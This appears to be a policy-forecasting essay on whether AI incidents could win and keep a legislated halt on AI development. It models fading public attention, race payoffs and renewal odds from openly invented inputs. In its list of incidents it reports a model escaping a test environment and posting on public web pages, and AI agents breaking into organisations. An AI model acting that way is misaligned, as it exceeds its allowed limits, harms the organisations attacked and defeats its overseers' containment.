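Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that fears of an AI disaster grew during the autumn. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine called this an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom expect such dangers to be a few years away. The most influential new evidence was a METR report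 of 5 November, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Four researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

People who hold this view often cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. The example supports the opposing view at least as well, because after 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed nuclear disarmament, failed to agree on terms and built tens of thousands of warheads.

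*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race to build artificial general intelligence to explain why fear may not slow anyone down. Each competitor compares the payoffs from finishing first and second, and a catastrophe costs both the same, whoever causes it. Suppose finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth nothing, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each competitor 50. The expected payoffs are 95 and −5. If a warning shot convinces both that a catastrophe would cost 200, the payoffs fall to 80 and −20. Both competitors are worse off, but finishing first is still worth 100 more than finishing second. If each also thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a warning shot gives it more reason to hurry.

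In the model, a warning shot matters only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as making developers liable for the damage or imposing a mandatory halt. The argument is therefore stronger against hoping for voluntary restraint than against legislation. The companies' pauses in 2026 are some evidence against the argument, though a delay of a few weeks sets a company back little in a long race.

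### The arithmetic of renewal

A six-month halt comes up for renewal after 26 weeks. If attention decays exponentially, the share of its peak that remains by then is 2^(−26/h), where h is the half-life in weeks. That share is 5% with a half-life of six weeks and 22% with a half-life of twelve weeks.

In points, for the earlier invented incident with its 17-point excess and 2-point threshold:

| How attention fades | Excess at first renewal, week 26 | Excess at second renewal, week 52 |
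|---|---|---|
| Half-life of six weeks | 0.8 points | 0.04 points |
| Half-life of twelve weeks | 3.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Half-life of six weeks for twelve weeks, then a slow power law (α = 0.3) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |

Pressure stays above the threshold at both renewals only under the slow power law. The table overstates the pressure at each renewal because it assumes the halt passes at the peak of attention. If a legislature took eight weeks to pass the halt, the first renewal would come in week 34, when attention would be at 2% of its peak with the shorter half-life and 14% with the longer.

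Supporters would gain little by shortening the halt so that the first renewal comes while people are still alarmed. With a six-week half-life, a three-month halt would reach its first renewal with 22% of the peak left, but its second would fall in week 26, with the same 5% as before. They would do better to ask for a longer first term, such as two years, though that is harder to pass.

Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that lawmakers introduced a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because the ban would not need renewal, it would require intense pressure only until the bill passed. But its supporters would have to define a technology that nobody has built yet, and a narrow definition would leave current training untouched.

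The same arithmetic applies to rules that an agency must write after a law passes. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Homeland Security Department 90 days to write its rules. With a six-week half-life, less than a quarter of the excess attention would have remained at the deadline even if Congress had passed the bill at the peak, and agencies often miss deadlines.

### The arithmetic of repetition

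New incidents can replace the attention that fades. If each incident adds a jump of J points that halves every h weeks, its total contribution over time is J × h ÷ ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Multiplying by the number of incidents per week gives the long-run average:

average extra attention = incidents per week × J × h ÷ ln 2

With a 10-point jump every eight weeks and a half-life of six weeks, long-run average attention is ⅛ × 10 × 6 ÷ 0.69, or about 10.8 points. Attention would eventually swing between about 16.6 points just after an incident and 6.6 points just before the next. It would stay well above the 2-point threshold, so the halt could survive repeated renewals.

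If each jump is 30% smaller than the last, which narrative numbing or familiarity might cause, the long-run average excess is zero however long the incidents continue. The jumps are then 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and so on. Over the first year the excess averages about 4.8 points, compared with about 9.9 if the jumps don't shrink. It drops below 2 points for good in about week 50 and averages less than 0.8 in the second year. The excess from a single 10-point incident would have fallen to 2 points in week 14, so six further incidents give supporters about 36 more weeks.

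If incidents escalate, the jumps might grow. If each jump were 30% larger than the last, the sixth incident, in week 40, would raise the excess to 53 points, more than the share of Americans who named terrorism just after the attacks of September 2001. Only a national catastrophe could do that, and a forecast based on six-week half-lives would then be irrelevant.

The formula must count only the incidents that people hear about. A July commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that the public knew of the Hugging Face breach only because both companies chose to disclose it, and that no existing policy on the most advanced models would have required them to. If companies disclosed only half of incidents, the average of 10.8 points would fall to 5.4. A mandatory reporting law might therefore do more than a protest movement to keep pressure on developers, but it might also make incidents seem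 routine, so that each one mattered less.

### Three conditional forecasts

These forecasts assume that the halt takes effect eight weeks after the first incident, with renewals in weeks 34 and 60. They also assume that President Trump remains opposed, so Congress would need 67 senators to override his veto. The attention figures are calculated from invented inputs. The odds are judgements that a forecaster could reasonably start from, not results of that calculation.

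| | One incident | Repeated incidents | One incident with lasting everyday harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attention | 10-point jump, half-life six weeks | First jump 10 points, another every eight weeks, each 30% smaller | 12 points that halve every six weeks, plus 8 that halve every year |
| Excess at first renewal | 0.2 points | 4.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Excess at second renewal | 0.01 points | 1.2 points | 3.6 points |
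| Chance that a halt takes effect | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Chance of a first renewal, if it does | 10% | 35% | 60% |

For a halt to be in force after a year, it must take effect and then be renewed. Multiplying the chances in the table's last two rows gives about 0.1%, 1% and 6%. The two chances aren't independent, because an incident frightening enough to win over 67 senators would probably leave more public attention afterward than the table assumes. The estimated chance of a halt taking effect is low mainly because several incidents in 2026 did not bring one to a vote. It is above zero because leaders sometimes reverse themselves, as Angela Merkel did on nuclear power after Fukushima.

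**One incident.** Suppose an AI agent breaks into a large company and does some damage, and nothing similar happens for a year. The developer would probably pause some of its work for a few weeks. Congress would hold hearings and perhaps pass a reporting rule later. If a halt did pass, almost nobody would still be pressing for it at the first renewal, so it would need another source of support, such as companies that had come to prefer it. The forecast assumes that public attention has a six-week half-life, which predicts an excess of 2.5 points or less in Gallup polls taken more than twelve weeks after the incident. Two consecutive polls in that period showing an excess above 5 points would refute the assumption if nothing new had happened. A floor vote on a halt would be a good reason to raise the 1% estimate, though it would not refute it by itself.

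In the repeated-incidents scenario, agents from several companies keep breaking into other organisations, and the public hears of a new case about every two months. Public pressure would probably last long enough to renew a halt once but not twice. Officials would have several chances to act, but they would be more likely to adopt isolation standards, audits and liability rules than a halt, because each new breach would look like another security failure. This forecast assumes that each incident raises the excess by less than the one before. If a fourth incident, similar to the first in kind and severity, raised the excess by 8 points or more instead of the predicted 3.4, that assumption would be wrong and the pressure could last for years.

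Counting the fourth incident as a repeat would be a mistake if it was new in some important way. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes "frog boiling", in which people get used to each small step and never notice the change. It also lists a group of laboratory researchers speaking out as a possible warning shot, but does not analyse this example. The events of September 2026 came close to it.

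**Lasting everyday harm.** An AI-driven attack closes hospitals or payment systems for weeks, and people continue to suffer from lost savings, higher bills or cancelled operations. The eight slow points in the table represent people who are still reminded of AI by this harm after news coverage fades. Those eight points would keep the excess above 2 points through the third renewal, in week 86.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* offers some support for giving everyday harm so much weight. It compares the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid, which were technically sophisticated but made little lasting impression abroad, with the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. The pipeline attack never touched the control systems, but it caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the American Southeast, and the White House became directly involved. However, only the pipeline attack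 happened in the United States, so distance could explain much of the difference in reaction.

Everyday harm may produce lasting pressure for something other than a halt. The same essay predicts that most of the anger will turn into demand for defensive AI, unless the disruption goes on for a long time. People who had lost savings might also want compensation first. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The vote was partly about permits, but it shows that a response to complaints about electricity costs can advance as part of legislation that many senators want. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and also called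 for a pause on AI development. If more candidates combined the two causes, opposition to data centres might become pressure for a pause.

The attention forecast would be wrong if the harm continued but the excess fell below 2 points within six months. The halt forecast would be wrong if attention stayed high but polls on remedies showed that most people wanted better defences and did not want to stop training.

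States could also act. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. A state halt is easier to pass than a national one, but a company can move its training elsewhere, so forecasters should count the two separately.

### Errors that ruin these forecasts

Picking only famous disasters makes incidents look far more powerful than they are. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several AI incidents from the nine months before August 2026 that had much less effect than the Hugging Face breach:

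- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The report made front pages, and Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.
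- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that its model Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages.
- On 1 July a security firm described what it called the first ransomware attacker to run entirely on AI agents.

After the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, leaders of a House subcommittee summoned Sam Altman to a briefing and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. A forecaster who studied only that case would expect officials to respond to every such incident. Counting the other four lowers the estimate to about one in five. Even that is rough, because the essay set out to find neglected incidents and so includes many of them. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face breach may have drawn attention partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance. If so, the size of the jump,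 like the number of disclosures, depends on developers' decisions.

The second error is treating poll results as a measure of political pressure, and the November election encouraged it. Crowell & Moring wrote that concern about AI played a "seminal role" in the midterms, citing the exit poll that asked about AI and data centres together. Elmore, who strongly favours a halt, concedes that a pause is popular with the public but "not their top issue". Suppose that in a congressional district with 300,000 voters, 65% want AI development slowed and 1% consider technology the country's biggest problem. Then 195,000 voters favour slowing AI, but at most 3,000 of them are likely to vote on it. A forecaster should use the 3,000 in the decay curve.

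Companies also act while public attention fades. Less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, Altman was in Washington pressing for the quick release of the model involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that Nvidia launched an industry alliance in response to the incident. It also noted that OpenAI had promised in its own policy to "halt further development" of any model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company did not reply when the reporter asked whether the model in the breach qualified.

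A Lawfare article argued that OpenAI had used the crisis to its advantage, but rejected the idea that the company had staged the breach. It used the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims, so that warnings about a product's danger also advertise its power. An incident that frightens voters may therefore also attract investors and customers, giving the company more money to oppose a halt.

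A forecaster can allow for this by raising the threshold over time. If industry lobbying raises the excess needed for a renewal from 2 points to 5 by week 34, repeated incidents, with 4.1 points, would no longer be enough, and lasting everyday harm, with 5.3, would barely be enough. Lobbying disclosures, new alliances and the companies' proposals become public within months, so the forecaster can revise the threshold well before the first renewal.
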